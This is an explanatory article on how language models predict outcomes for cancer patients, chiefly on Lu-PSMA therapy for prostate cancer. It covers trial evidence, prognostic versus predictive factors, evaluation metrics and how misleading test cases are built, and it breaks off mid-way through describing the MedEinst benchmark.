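# Surface-feature shortcuts in language-model predictions of cancer outcomes

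## How a language model predicts a cancer patient's outcome

Predicting a cancer patient's outcome means estimating whether a treatment will work or how long the patient will live. Doctors base these predictions on the stage of the disease (how far it has spread), test results and the patient's general condition. Statisticians have for decades built formulas from tables of the same facts. Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, can use the written records directly, without training on the particular task. A user pastes in the record with a question, and the model returns a prediction in words or numbers.

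Such predictions can inform ordinary decisions. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* that when a patient leaves hospital, the oncology team has to decide how soon to arrange follow-up and whether a conversation about supportive care can wait. A reliable forecast of treatment response could spare some people months of a drug that does little for them. Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* that people with a new diagnosis may now ask a chatbot, "how long do I have?"

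### The disease and the treatment

Advanced prostate cancer is a useful test case because one of its newer treatments works well in some patients and barely at all in others. Prostate tumours usually depend on male hormones to grow, and hormone therapy suppresses those hormones. Cancer that has spread to other parts of the body and no longer responds to this therapy is called metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancer (mCRPC), where "castration" means suppressing testosterone with drugs or surgery. Treatment at this stage may extend life but, according to Mayo Clinic, isn't likely to cure the cancer.

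Doctors follow the disease with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that both healthy and cancerous prostate cells make. According to Mayo Clinic, a rising PSA level during hormone therapy is sometimes the first sign of resistance. A fall in PSA of at least 50% after treatment counts as a PSA response.

Another protein, prostate-specific membrane antigen (PSMA), sits on the surface of prostate cancer cells. For a PSMA PET scan, staff inject a small amount of a radioactive tracer that binds to this protein, and the scanner shows where the tracer has collected. Lu-PSMA therapy attaches radioactive lutetium-177 to a molecule that binds to PSMA, so that the radiation reaches the cells that carry the protein. The drug, formerly called 177Lu-PSMA-617 and now Pluvicto, won its first US approval in March 2022 (Landenberger, 2022, *US FDA approves Novartis' radioligand therapy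 and imaging agent*). The US drug regulator later extended its use to patients for whom chemotherapy can wait (FDA, 2025) and then, in July 2026, to patients whose cancer still responds to hormone therapy (FDA, 2026). Doctors use a PSMA scan to select patients and give them up to six intravenous doses, six weeks apart.

Even in patients selected this way, results vary widely. In VISION, the trial behind the first approval, 46% of patients had a PSA response, compared with 66% in the smaller TheraP trial, according to *TheraAgent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Slowing the tumour also doesn't necessarily lengthen life. In PSMAfore, the trial behind the 2025 extension, patients on the drug went a median of 9.3 months before their scans showed progression or they died, compared with 5.6 months for patients who changed hormone drug. Median survival was 24.5 months for patients on the drug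 and 23.1 months for the comparison group, a difference that chance could explain. The FDA notice also reports that 60% of the comparison group later switched to the drug, which makes the survival comparison harder to interpret.

These records also use the ECOG scale of general condition, which the Eastern Cooperative Oncology Group, now ECOG-ACRIN, published in 1982. SEER's *ECOG Performance Status* describes patients at grade 0 as fully active and those at grade 1 as able to do light work but nothing strenuous. Patients at grade 2 can look after themselves and are up for more than half of their waking hours, but cannot work. Those at grade 3 are capable of only limited self-care and spend more than half of their waking hours in a bed or chair. Grade 4 means complete disability, and grade 5 means death.

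### From patient summary to answer

The model receives a text summary of the patient. For patients on Lu-PSMA therapy, Chen and colleagues gathered PSMA scan reports with the position and brightness of each tumour deposit, laboratory values (PSA, kidney and liver tests, blood counts), and clinical records with earlier treatments, other illnesses and ECOG grade. They then asked two yes/no questions, whether PSA would fall by at least 50% within two treatment cycles and whether the patient would live more than 12 months after treatment. A short invented summary might read: "Man of 71, ECOG 1, PSA 60, mild anaemia, several bone metastases with strong PSMA uptake, liver clear, chemotherapy last year."

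Real patient records are long and messy, and researchers often shorten them. When a hospital discharge summary ran past 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Zhan and colleagues kept only the first 2,000 and the last 1,000. This cut the middle out of 37% to 66% of the summaries, depending on the type of cancer, so the model could not use any fact that appeared only there.

The simplest way to get a prediction is to demand one of two words. Zhan and colleagues told their model to reply POSITIVE for a patient it expected to be alive 90 days after discharge and NEGATIVE for any other, and they started its reply for it with "The correct answer is". A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, so at the point where the answer word is due, a researcher can look up the probability of each candidate and compute a score for death:

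score = P(NEGATIVE) / (P(NEGATIVE) + P(POSITIVE))

If NEGATIVE has a probability of 0.60 and POSITIVE 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.75. The score measures only how strongly the model favours NEGATIVE over POSITIVE, so 0.75 does not necessarily mean that 75% of such patients die.

Alternatively, the user can ask the model to write a percentage, which is often the only option with a commercial chatbot. This seems to work less well. *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper on predicting risk from hospital measurements, cites a comparison of six open-source models on five medical datasets, in which written percentages separated patients less well than probabilities read from the answer word. The gap was wider for small models and for datasets in which one outcome was much more common than the other.

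Survival times are harder to obtain. Saluja, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer type, stage and prognosis assessment from pathology reports using LLMs*, found that language models were poorly suited to estimating survival in years and tended towards extreme forecasts, either very hopeful or very grim. They instead gave the model the mean survival time for the patient's cancer, along with eight worked examples, and asked whether the patient would outlive that mean. Most models still did badly. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues had a 2026 model estimate the patient's chance of being alive at each of 21 points over ten years, and derived an expected survival time from the resulting curve.

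### Judging the answers

In an invented example, a model scores ten patients for their risk of dying within a year, and three of them die in that time.

| Patient | Score for death | Outcome | Answer at threshold 0.5 | Answer at threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | died | dies | dies |
| B | 0.90 | died | dies | dies |
| C | 0.85 | survived | dies | dies |
| D | 0.80 | died | dies | dies |
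| E | 0.70 | survived | dies | survives |
| F | 0.65 | survived | dies | survives |
| G | 0.60 | survived | dies | survives |
| H | 0.40 | survived | survives | survives |
| I | 0.30 | survived | survives | survives |
| J | 0.20 | survived | survives | survives |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. At a threshold of 0.5, the model correctly predicts the outcome for six patients out of ten, but answering "survives" every time would be correct for seven. Any accuracy figure should therefore be compared with the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. In Zhan and colleagues' data, which covered 11 types of cancer, always predicting survival gave an average accuracy of 83.6%. Their model reached 46.9% with one wording of the question and 75.1% with another.

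Discrimination is how well the scores rank patients who died above patients who survived. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the share of all pairs of one patient who died and one who survived in which the patient who died has the higher score. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table has 21 such pairs, and all but one are in the right order, so the AUROC is 20/21, or about 0.95. The exception is D, who died but scored below C, who survived. The model therefore ranks these patients very well, but it still does worse than a rule that uses no information about them.

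The contradiction comes from the decision threshold, the score above which a prediction counts as "yes". With the threshold at 0.75, the same scores give nine correct answers. Choosing a threshold is a medical decision because false positives and false negatives do different harm, and a threshold picked to maximise accuracy gives them equal weight. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of a model for ovarian tumours. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for extensive surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for every cancer treated.

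Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The ten scores add up to 6.35, so the model in effect predicted more than six deaths, but only three occurred. Halving every score lowers the total to 3.2 and doesn't change the AUROC, because the patients stay in the same order. But every score is then below 0.5, so at that threshold the model identifies none of the three patients who died, even though its accuracy rises from 60% to 70%.

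For survival times, researchers use the concordance index, or C-index, a relative of the AUROC. It is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order. Censoring makes some pairs impossible to compare, because if a patient was alive at the last visit, researchers know only that death comes after that date. *CACSurv* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that estimating each patient's time in isolation does not guarantee a sensible order between patients. Its method, which trains a language model to compare patients, reached an average C-index of 0.722 over six groups of patients, 4.2 percentage points above the best language model that estimated times one by one.

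### Outside documents and several agents

A common addition to the plain prompt in this field is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages relevant to the question in a document collection and adds them to the prompt. For example, Chen and colleagues built a collection of 23 publications on Lu-PSMA therapy, and their system retrieves trial results from it that match the patient.

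A multi-agent system divides a task among several runs of a language model, each with its own instructions and often its own part of the data, and combines their outputs. In TheraAgent, one agent extracts facts from the scan report, another from the laboratory values and a third from the clinical history. A fourth agent then merges these facts into a single profile.

### Prognosis from real clinical notes

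Language models can extract useful information about survival from routine hospital paperwork. The evidence comes from *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients* (Kiermeyer, Lenfers and colleagues, PLOS Digital Health, 2026), which studied 2,708 patients with non-small cell lung cancer and 814 with colon cancer at University Hospital Essen in Germany. It used only notes and discharge reports written before treatment began at the hospital. Nearly half of the lung patients and more than half of the colon patients had stage IV disease, meaning the cancer had spread to distant organs.

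The hospital ran Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, inside its own network. From each patient's documents, the model extracted the sites of metastasis, other illnesses and seven yes/no findings such as pain, breathlessness and impaired mobility. It also scored the patient's physical condition and likelihood of survival from 0 to 100. Kiermeyer and colleagues combined this output with stage, age and sex and used a random survival forest to make the final prediction. This statistical method combines many decision trees and learns from recorded outcomes. They trained it on nine tenths of the patients and tested it on the remaining tenth, rotating which tenth they held out.

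| Information used | C-index, lung | C-index, colon |
|---|---|---|
| Stage alone | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Stage, age, sex (and tumour type for lung) | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus a numerical encoding of the text | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| The same, plus the language model's findings and scores | 0.72 | 0.70 |

For lung cancer, all of the improvement over stage came from the notes. For colon cancer, more than half came from age and sex, and the difference between the last two rows was small enough to be chance. A C-index of 0.72 also means that the system ranks more than a quarter of comparable pairs of patients in the wrong order. The gain came from a combined system that learned from thousands of local outcomes, which a chatbot user does not have.

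The model's judgements were of mixed quality. When the researchers checked illnesses that appeared in its output but not in the hospital's coded records, they found support in the notes for 266 of 269 for lung patients and 242 of 251 for colon patients. Its score for physical condition correlated in the expected direction, but loosely, with the ECOG grades that doctors had recorded (−0.36 and −0.42, negative because a high ECOG grade means poor condition). One of the seven findings, "high-risk status", was less reliable. The model applied it to 73% of lung patients with stage I disease, the earliest stage. After adjustment for stage and the other findings, lung patients with the label died at 0.71 times the rate of those without it. Overlap between the findings may explain part of that reversal, but this general impression of danger was still a poor guide to who would die. Impaired mobility,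 a more concrete finding, was associated with a death rate nearly 1.8 times as high in both cancers.

Kiermeyer and colleagues also looked for groups in which the system did worse, and found stable discrimination across age, sex, stage and tumour type. A hospital database can list those groups, but it has no field for patients whose records look alarming at first glance and whose fuller picture is good, or the reverse. A small number of such patients hardly changes an average. A model that is right about 85 of 90 straightforward patients and 2 of 10 misleading ones is 87% accurate overall. Chen and colleagues tested for this problem with 400 synthetic cases, a fifth of them misleading by design. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o was right in 66.8% of all cases but only 40.0% of the misleading ones, which is worse than the 50% expected from coin tosses.

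## Surface cues, prognostic factors and predictive factors

Research on Lu-PSMA therapy doesn't support a clean division between superficial and real details in a patient summary, because some details that look superficial also help to forecast survival. Chen and colleagues seem to imply such a division when they describe their misleading cases as ones where "surface features contradict true prognostic factors".

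A prognostic factor is a characteristic of the patient or tumour associated with the outcome under a given treatment or no treatment. A predictive factor changes how much one treatment helps compared with another. The names are confusing because both kinds of factor "predict" something in the everyday sense. A surface cue is a conspicuous detail that suggests an outcome by itself and that the forecaster weighs too heavily given the other facts they know, so whether a detail is a surface cue depends partly on the forecaster.

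The first two definitions can be written in symbols. Let p(A, high) be the chance of a good outcome on treatment A for patients with a high value of some factor. The factor is prognostic under A if p(A, high) differs from p(A, low). It is predictive for A against B if the benefit of A differs between the two groups:

p(A, high) − p(B, high) ≠ p(A, low) − p(B, low)

Whether a drug's benefit differs between groups can depend on the scale used to measure it. A drug that cuts the risk of death from 40% to 20% in one group and from 10% to 5% in another halves the risk in both, but it prevents 20 deaths per 100 patients in the first group and five in the second.

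Researchers need a comparison group to find a predictive factor, because patients who all took drug A provide no information about drug B. Chen and colleagues ask about PSA response and survival past 12 months in patients who will receive Lu-PSMA therapy in any case, so strictly speaking, their two questions require only factors that are prognostic under that therapy. Predictive factors matter when a doctor is choosing between treatments.

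### The two main trials

Sartor, de Bono and colleagues (2021) reported the VISION trial in *Lutetium-177–PSMA-617 for Metastatic Castration-Resistant Prostate Cancer*. They randomly assigned 831 patients in North America and Europe, two to one, to Lu-PSMA therapy plus standard care or to standard care alone. Every patient's cancer had progressed despite at least one of the newer hormone drugs and one or two regimens of taxanes, a family of chemotherapy drugs. Patients also needed an ECOG grade of 0 to 2, a life expectancy of at least six months, and a PSMA scan showing at least one metastasis brighter than the liver and no sizeable metastasis that failed to take up the tracer.

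In VISION, median survival was 15.3 months with the drug and 11.3 months without it. The hazard ratio was 0.62, meaning that patients on the drug died at 62% of the rate of the others. Standard care excluded chemotherapy, so the trial compared the drug with fairly weak alternatives. The 2026 review *Radiopharmaceuticals and theranostics* reports PSA response rates of 46% with the drug and 7% without it.

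The TheraP investigators randomly assigned 200 men at 11 Australian centres to Lu-PSMA therapy or cabazitaxel, a taxane known to prolong life at this stage. PSA responses were more common with Lu-PSMA therapy, at 66% against 37%. In *Overall survival with [¹⁷⁷Lu]Lu-PSMA-617 versus cabazitaxel*, Hofman, Emmett and colleagues (2024) reported that survival was about the same, averaging 19.1 months over the first three years in the Lu-PSMA group and 19.6 months in the cabazitaxel group. The investigators had not designed the trial to detect a survival difference, and 32% of the Lu-PSMA group and 20% of the cabazitaxel group received the other drug after their assigned treatment.

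Patient selection may explain part of the gap between 46% and 66%. Besides the PSMA scan, TheraP used a second scan with FDG, a radioactive sugar that collects in fast-growing tumours, and excluded men with tumours that showed up on FDG but not on PSMA. It also required much brighter PSMA uptake than VISION did. These scans ruled out 27% of the men registered for TheraP, while the PSMA criteria in VISION ruled out 13% of the patients scanned. VISION's patients had also received more treatment before the trial, and 38% had taken cabazitaxel.

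The figures 66% and 37% are thus the response rates for TheraP's two treatments. As an example of the evidence their system retrieves, Chen and colleagues give a passage that mistakenly reports them as the rates for patients with high and low PSMA uptake. The trial's own analysis by uptake gives quite different numbers.

### PSA response by uptake and treatment

Buteau, Martin and colleagues (2022) did that analysis in *PSMA and FDG-PET as predictive and prognostic biomarkers*. They measured the average tracer concentration across each man's whole tumour volume, as a standardised uptake value, and split the men at a preset value of 10. The table shows how many had a PSA response. Its last column is calculated from the counts, not the rounded percentages.

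| PSMA uptake | Lu-PSMA therapy | Cabazitaxel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (10 or more) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 45 points |
| Lower (under 10) | 33 of 64 (52%) | 23 of 71 (32%) | 19 points |
| All men | 65 of 99 (66%) | 37 of 101 (37%) | 29 points |

Uptake is prognostic under Lu-PSMA therapy, since 91% of men with high uptake responded, compared with 52% of the rest. It is also predictive, because the response rate was 45 percentage points higher with Lu-PSMA therapy than with cabazitaxel in men with high uptake, but only 19 points higher in the rest. The odds of a response were 12.2 times as high with Lu-PSMA therapy as with cabazitaxel in the high-uptake group and 2.2 times as high in the lower-uptake group. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.039 after correction for multiple tests), but the groups were small, and the true value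 of the 12.2 figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3.4 to 59.

The analysis counts sixteen men in the cabazitaxel group as non-responders although they never received the drug. Buteau and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the value of uptake as a marker. The 2025 review *Therapeutic Advances in Metastatic Prostate Cancer* reports that the overall response rate for cabazitaxel was 44%, rather than 37%, among men who started treatment.

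The correct figures can change a prediction. A system that answers "yes" whenever the chance of a response is above one half would answer "no" for a patient in the lower group if given the misquoted 37%, but "yes" if given the real table's 52%. Even the lower group had fairly bright tumours, because the investigators had excluded men with low uptake. In the quarter of participants with the least uptake, 29% responded to Lu-PSMA therapy and 43% to cabazitaxel, but this reversal could easily be due to chance because the groups had only 21 and 28 men.

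A tumour that collects more tracer should also collect more of the drug, so there is a physical reason for uptake to be predictive. FDG has no such link to the drug. Buteau and colleagues expected men with a large volume of FDG-positive tumour to do worse on either treatment. Across both groups, 38% of these men had a PSA response, compared with 56% of the others. FDG volume was therefore prognostic in this trial, but the researchers found no evidence that it was predictive, because the advantage of Lu-PSMA therapy did not clearly differ with volume (p = 0.40).

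Whether a factor is predictive can depend on the outcome measured. When Hofman and colleagues repeated the analysis for survival, men with high PSMA uptake died at 0.58 times the rate of the rest, and the ratio was similar on Lu-PSMA therapy (0.56) and on cabazitaxel (0.62). The hazard ratio between the two drugs was close to 1 whether uptake was high (0.96) or lower (1.07). In the same 200 men, uptake was therefore predictive for PSA response but only prognostic for survival. Many patients switched drugs, however, which could have hidden a modest predictive effect on survival.

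VISION produced a similar pattern. Herrmann, Gafita and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariable models of outcomes with [177Lu]Lu-PSMA-617*, tested whether any of 29 characteristics changed the drug's benefit. Higher uptake was associated with a larger benefit in PSA response, but no characteristic significantly changed the benefit in survival or time to progression. They also cite a VISION substudy in which the benefit in survival and time to progression did seem to grow with uptake, without a clear cut-off, so it remains unclear whether uptake predicts those benefits.

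Even the direction of a prognostic factor can depend on the setting. Sartor and colleagues cite earlier research in which high PSMA expression was associated with shorter survival, but in the trials of Lu-PSMA therapy, strong uptake was associated with longer survival. A language model trained on the older research could reasonably predict shorter survival for patients with strong uptake.

### What the nomograms contain

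Doctors rarely judge a patient on one factor. A nomogram is a chart that gives points for each of several characteristics and converts the total into a probability. Gafita, Calais and colleagues (2021) published the first nomograms for this therapy in *Nomograms to predict outcomes after ¹⁷⁷Lu-PSMA therapy*. They used the records of 270 men treated at six centres in Germany, the United States and Australia. They built the charts using data from the 196 men at three of the centres and tested them on the 74 men at the other three.

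Gafita and colleagues started with 18 candidate factors and applied a statistical method that shrinks the weight of weak ones, often to zero. Their nomograms for survival and PSA progression used the time since diagnosis, earlier chemotherapy, haemoglobin, and the location and amount of tumour on the PSMA scan. In the test group, the survival nomogram had a C-index of 0.72. Median survival was 24.9 months for men classed as low-risk and 7.4 months for those classed as high-risk.

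Earlier chemotherapy and tumour burden are therefore part of a tool that still predicted outcomes when tested at new hospitals, though a critic might dismiss both details as superficial. Tumour burden was also linked to survival in TheraP, where men with 20 or fewer metastatic sites died at 0.42 times the rate of men with more, whichever drug they took.

Herrmann and colleagues built their own nomograms from the 551 VISION patients assigned to the drug. Taken one at a time in the full trial population, 22 of the 29 characteristics were associated with survival. Taken together, only ten earned a place:

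- the peak PSMA uptake anywhere in the body, and whether lymph nodes showed up on the scan
- the time since diagnosis and the use of opioid painkillers
- haemoglobin and the counts of two kinds of white blood cell (lymphocytes and neutrophils)
- three enzymes measured in blood: alkaline phosphatase, lactate dehydrogenase and aspartate aminotransferase

The number of metastases was considered but not included. Neither was the number of earlier taxanes included, although patients who had taken one taxane lived longer than those who had taken two. The nomogram for PSA response was much shorter and used only peak uptake, lymphocytes and alkaline phosphatase.

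The omitted factors may still be real ones. Peak uptake and average uptake were so closely correlated (0.82) that Herrmann and colleagues allowed only one of them in each selection. Average uptake, the measure that worked in TheraP, dropped out because another measure gave nearly the same information. Something similar may have happened to the number of metastases, since alkaline phosphatase tends to rise when cancer spreads through bone, and lactate dehydrogenase often rises with the amount of tumour.

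The lesion count was more important in a later set of nomograms, which drew on 2,414 patients at all stages of prostate cancer. The key predictors of survival included tumour volume, average uptake and the total number of lesions, according to *Visceral metastases, platelet dynamics, and PSA decline*. When several factors overlap, which ones a model keeps depends on the patients and on what else the researchers measured.

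The tools also lose some accuracy when used on patients other than those they were built from. Gafita and colleagues' survival nomogram reached a C-index of 0.67 on the VISION patients, compared with 0.73 for the nomogram that Herrmann and colleagues built from VISION itself. The 0.73 is an internal estimate, because they had no separate group of patients to test on.

When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the nomograms without PSMA uptake, the AUROC for PSA response fell from 0.72 to 0.64, but the C-index for survival stayed at 0.73. High uptake, which they treat as a true prognostic factor, therefore added almost nothing to the ranking of patients by survival once the model had the blood tests and history. This complicates the contrast between surface and true features, because a forecaster who confidently predicts a long life from a bright scan could be making the same kind of mistake as one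 who predicts an early death from many metastases.

### How a real factor becomes a surface cue

The difference is how much weight a detail should get given the rest of the summary. Its marginal weight is how much the outcome differs between patients with and without it when the forecaster knows nothing else about them. Its conditional weight is how much the outcome differs between patients with and without it who are alike in the other known respects.

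The table below gives deaths within a year among 200 invented patients who all receive the same treatment.

| | Poor blood tests | Good blood tests | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many metastases | 56 of 80 (70%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 61 of 100 (61%) |
| Few metastases | 13 of 20 (65%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 29 of 100 (29%) |
| All | 69 of 100 (69%) | 21 of 100 (21%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |

The number of metastases is a useful clue on its own. 61% of patients with many metastases die, compared with 29% of patients with few, so its marginal weight is 32 percentage points. But the gap is only five points among patients with poor blood tests (70% compared with 65%), and also five points among those with good blood tests. Most of the 32-point gap arises because patients with many metastases usually have poor blood tests too.

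One way a forecaster can overweight the number of metastases is by ignoring the blood tests. The forecaster then assigns a 61% risk of death instead of 25% to a patient with many metastases and good blood tests, and 29% instead of 65% to a patient with few metastases and poor blood tests.

The other mistake is to use both facts as if they were independent. The overall odds of death are 90 to 110. Having many metastases is 1.91 times as common among patients who died as among survivors, and having poor blood tests is 2.72 times as common. Multiplying the odds by both numbers gives about 4.26 to 1, or an 81% risk, for a patient with both bad signs. The true figure is 70%, because the two facts share information and the forecaster has counted it twice.

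Simple yes/no rules show how accurate a shortcut can be. Predicting death for every patient with many metastases, and survival for everyone else, is right for 132 of the 200 patients. The equivalent rule for blood tests is right for 148. The two rules make the same prediction for 160 patients, so the difference comes entirely from the 40 whose signs conflict. Of those 40, the metastasis rule is right for 12 and the blood-test rule for 28.

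If the summary leaves out the blood tests, the number of metastases should count for its full 32 points, because it may then be the best evidence available. The same detail can be a surface cue when the record is complete.

Some cues remain about as informative after adjustment for other clinical factors. In TheraP, men with a large FDG volume had 0.48 times the odds of a PSA response. After Buteau and colleagues adjusted for general condition, alkaline phosphatase, haemoglobin, and bone and liver metastases, the odds ratio was almost unchanged at 0.50, though less certain (p = 0.053). FDG volume also remained prognostic for survival after the same adjustments. A forecaster who gave it the same importance before and after reading the rest of the record would not be far wrong.

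### Three difficult patients

When a man has high PSMA uptake, many bone metastases are a poor reason to predict that his PSA will not respond to Lu-PSMA therapy. GPT-4o cited this alarming-sounding feature when it wrongly predicted failure in one of Chen and colleagues' cases. Only nine of the 99 men assigned to Lu-PSMA therapy in TheraP had no bone metastases, so at least 23 of the 32 high-uptake men who responded must have had them. *PSMA-Targeting Radiopharmaceuticals for Prostate Cancer Therapy* describes a much more extreme case, a patient in an earlier Australian trial with widespread disease and a PSA above 900, whose PSA fell by 99% and whose scans cleared completely. He was an exceptional responder, so his case shows only that such a result is possible.

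The same metastases matter more for survival. In TheraP, men with more than 20 sites died at about 2.4 times the rate of men with fewer (the inverse of the hazard ratio of 0.42). This figure is not adjusted for other factors, and accounting for blood tests would probably reduce it. Still, a forecaster could reasonably expect this man's PSA to fall while worrying about how long he will live. "Bone metastases" without a number is much less informative, since about nine in ten patients in both trials had them.

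The second man has only three metastases, but one is in the liver. The low count is conspicuous and reassuring, while the liver metastasis is the reason for concern. In VISION, liver metastases were associated with shorter survival, earlier progression and fewer PSA responses. They were retained as a predictor in the nomogram for progression but not in the one for survival, which includes three enzymes that may provide some of the same information.

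The evidence from smaller studies is less clear. *Personalized [177Lu]Lutetium-PSMA Therapy for Patients with Pre-Treated Castration-Resistant Prostate Cancer*, a retrospective study of 86 patients at one centre, found no significant link between liver metastases and worse prognosis. If the share of patients with liver metastases was similar to VISION's 15%, the comparison rested on about 13 people, too few to rule out a large effect. TheraP also found no significant link with PSA response, but only 20 of its 200 participants had metastases in the liver or any other internal organ. VISION's result deserves more trust because the trial was larger, and for this man liver metastases should carry more weight than the count.

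Published figures for this factor also need checking against the original paper. Chen and colleagues quote a VISION hazard ratio of 2.1 for death with liver metastases. For the absence of metastases in internal organs, they give 0.48 in one place, roughly the inverse of 2.1, and 0.67 in another. In Sartor and colleagues' paper, 0.67 is the effect on progression that the investigators designed the trial to detect, which is unrelated to where a tumour is. The match may be a coincidence.

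The third man's cancer has progressed after docetaxel, the usual first taxane. This is bad news relative to all men who might receive Lu-PSMA therapy, though not relative to every comparison group. About a fifth of Gafita and colleagues' patients had never had docetaxel, so chemotherapy history could help distinguish between patients, and their nomograms used it. In PSMAfore, where patients could still put off chemotherapy, median survival on Lu-PSMA therapy was about nine months longer than in VISION, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

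Earlier docetaxel can't distinguish between patients in TheraP, because every participant had taken it. All 65 men who responded to Lu-PSMA therapy had cancer that had progressed after docetaxel. A forecaster who starts from TheraP's 66% response rate and then lowers the estimate for failed chemotherapy counts that failure twice, since the 66% already reflects it. The number of earlier taxanes can distinguish between patients in VISION, where 42% had taken more than one, but it added too little to be included in the nomogram.

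### Cues with no medical content

All of these details describe the disease or its treatment. A spurious cue carries no biological information about the patient and predicts outcomes only because of how the data were collected. For example, a hospital with unusually sick patients might print its own label in the corner of every X-ray. A program trained on images from several hospitals could learn to treat that label as a sign of severe disease. It would score well on new images from the same hospitals but fail wherever the label was different or missing.

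Zhu, Gou and colleagues (2026) describe a real case in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*. Some programs for detecting COVID-19 relied on features such as the patient's position in the image instead of signs of the disease. Position is less arbitrary than a printed label, because people who are too ill to stand are X-rayed lying down. It may therefore help indicate how sick a patient is, but not whether COVID-19 is the cause.

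Imagined edits to the record help to distinguish a cue that has no bearing on prognosis from a real prognostic factor that a model uses as a shortcut. Changing the label on an X-ray does not change the patient's prognosis, so a good forecast should stay the same. Changing "three metastases" to "thirty" describes a sicker patient, so a good forecast should usually change, by an amount that depends on the blood tests, the scan and the history. The remedies also differ, because a hospital can crop the labels out of its images without losing anything of medical value, whereas deleting the metastases from a patient summary would also remove information needed for the forecast.

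## What makes a case misleading and how such cases are built

In a misleading case, the surface cues point to one outcome and the full set of prognostic factors points to the other. For example, a cancer patient's record can look worse than the patient's real prospects. A careful doctor can recognise such a case before treatment starts, which makes it a fair test of a forecaster. A surprising outcome, such as a patient doing better than anyone had reason to expect, is not a fair test. It contradicts the cue, whatever the other factors suggested, and nobody can recognise it until the result comes in.

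In an invented group of 200 patients, the metastasis count and blood tests conflict in 40. These are the misleading cases, because the blood tests are the better guide. Choosing every patient whose outcome contradicted the metastasis count would give a very different group of 68: 39 with many metastases who survived the year and 29 with few who died.

| Patients | Number | Metastasis rule right | Blood-test rule right |
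|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading cases | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| Surprising outcomes | 68 | 0 | 28 |
| Everyone | 200 | 132 | 148 |

The blood-test rule is the best yes/no rule for these patients. It is right for 70% of the misleading cases but only 41% of the surprising outcomes. For the 40 surprising outcomes it misses, the number of metastases and the blood tests both pointed to the wrong outcome, so nobody could have identified these patients from those two facts. For example, 24 of them survived despite many metastases and poor blood tests.

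### Selecting cases by outcome

Suppose 100 patients have the same relevant details in their records, and each has a 30% chance of responding to a drug. The best yes/no prediction is "no" for every patient, and it will be right about 70 times. If an evaluator then labels the 30 or so patients who responded "misleading" and scores forecasters only on them, a forecaster who made the best prediction for every patient will score 0%.

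| Answer for each patient | Right among the 30 responders | Right among all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 70 |
| Coin toss | 15 | 50 |
| Always "yes" | 30 | 30 |

The ranking among the responders is the reverse of the ranking among all patients. Asking for probabilities doesn't solve the problem. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for a response and 0 for none, so lower is better. A correct forecast of 30% averages 0.21 over the whole group, and a far too hopeful forecast of 80% averages 0.46. Among the responders alone, the 80% forecast scores better, with 0.04 against 0.49 for the 30% forecast.

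Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 observations, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. One forecaster knew the predictable part exactly. Another knew it too but added 2.5 to every forecast, a huge exaggeration given that only 5% of observations exceed 1.64. The average error over all cases was 0.64 for the accurate forecaster and 2.51 for the exaggerator. Among the highest 5% of observations, however, the exaggerator had the smaller average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35. The reversal disappeared when the predictable part was large enough, but cancer survival is not that predictable. Even the nomograms for Lu-PSMA therapy put more than a quarter of comparable pairs of patients in the wrong order.

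Evaluators can avoid this problem by grouping cases by forecast rather than by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) recommends this for supermarket sales. Every item that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, so anyone who looks only at those items will conclude that the forecasts were too high. For cancer patients, an evaluator would collect everyone with a forecast near 30% and check that about 30 in 100 responded. An evaluator can also select patients by anything in the record before treatment, including a conflict between metastases and blood tests, as long as every selected patient stays in the test regardless of outcome.

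The medical literature can also introduce selection bias, because journals tend to publish case reports about unusual patients. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models on 419 published cases of colorectal cancer, counting the treatment the doctors gave as the correct answer. All nine models answered incorrectly on 278 cases (66%), compared with 36% of 1,586 questions built from treatment guidelines. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that case reports over-represent atypical treatment, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks knowledge of the guidelines. A model that always recommended standard care could score badly even if its advice was sound.

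### Pairs that differ in one decisive fact

A counterfactual pair is two descriptions of a patient that differ only in the facts that decide the answer. If a model's answer changes, the edit is the likely cause. If the answer doesn't change when it should, the model gave the edited facts too little weight. The design can't show how often such cases arise in a clinic, because a researcher writes the edits.

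Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 of these pairs, covering 49 diseases. (This is a different team from the one behind TheraAgent.) The name refers to the Einstellung effect, a term from psychology for sticking with a familiar solution after the problem has changed. The team built the pairs in four stages:

1. They started with 226,814 patients from DDXPlus, a public dataset of simulated patients, and kept those for whom the true disease and its closest rival had almost the same probability (a gap of less than 0.5%).
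2. A language model turned each patient's list of findings into a first-person account, which became the "control" case.
3. A language model found the phrase that best supported the original disease, chose a comparable finding typical of the rival disease, and rewrote that one sentence. The result was the "trap" case.
4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the trap case, and the pair survived only if at least two of them accepted the new diagnosis.

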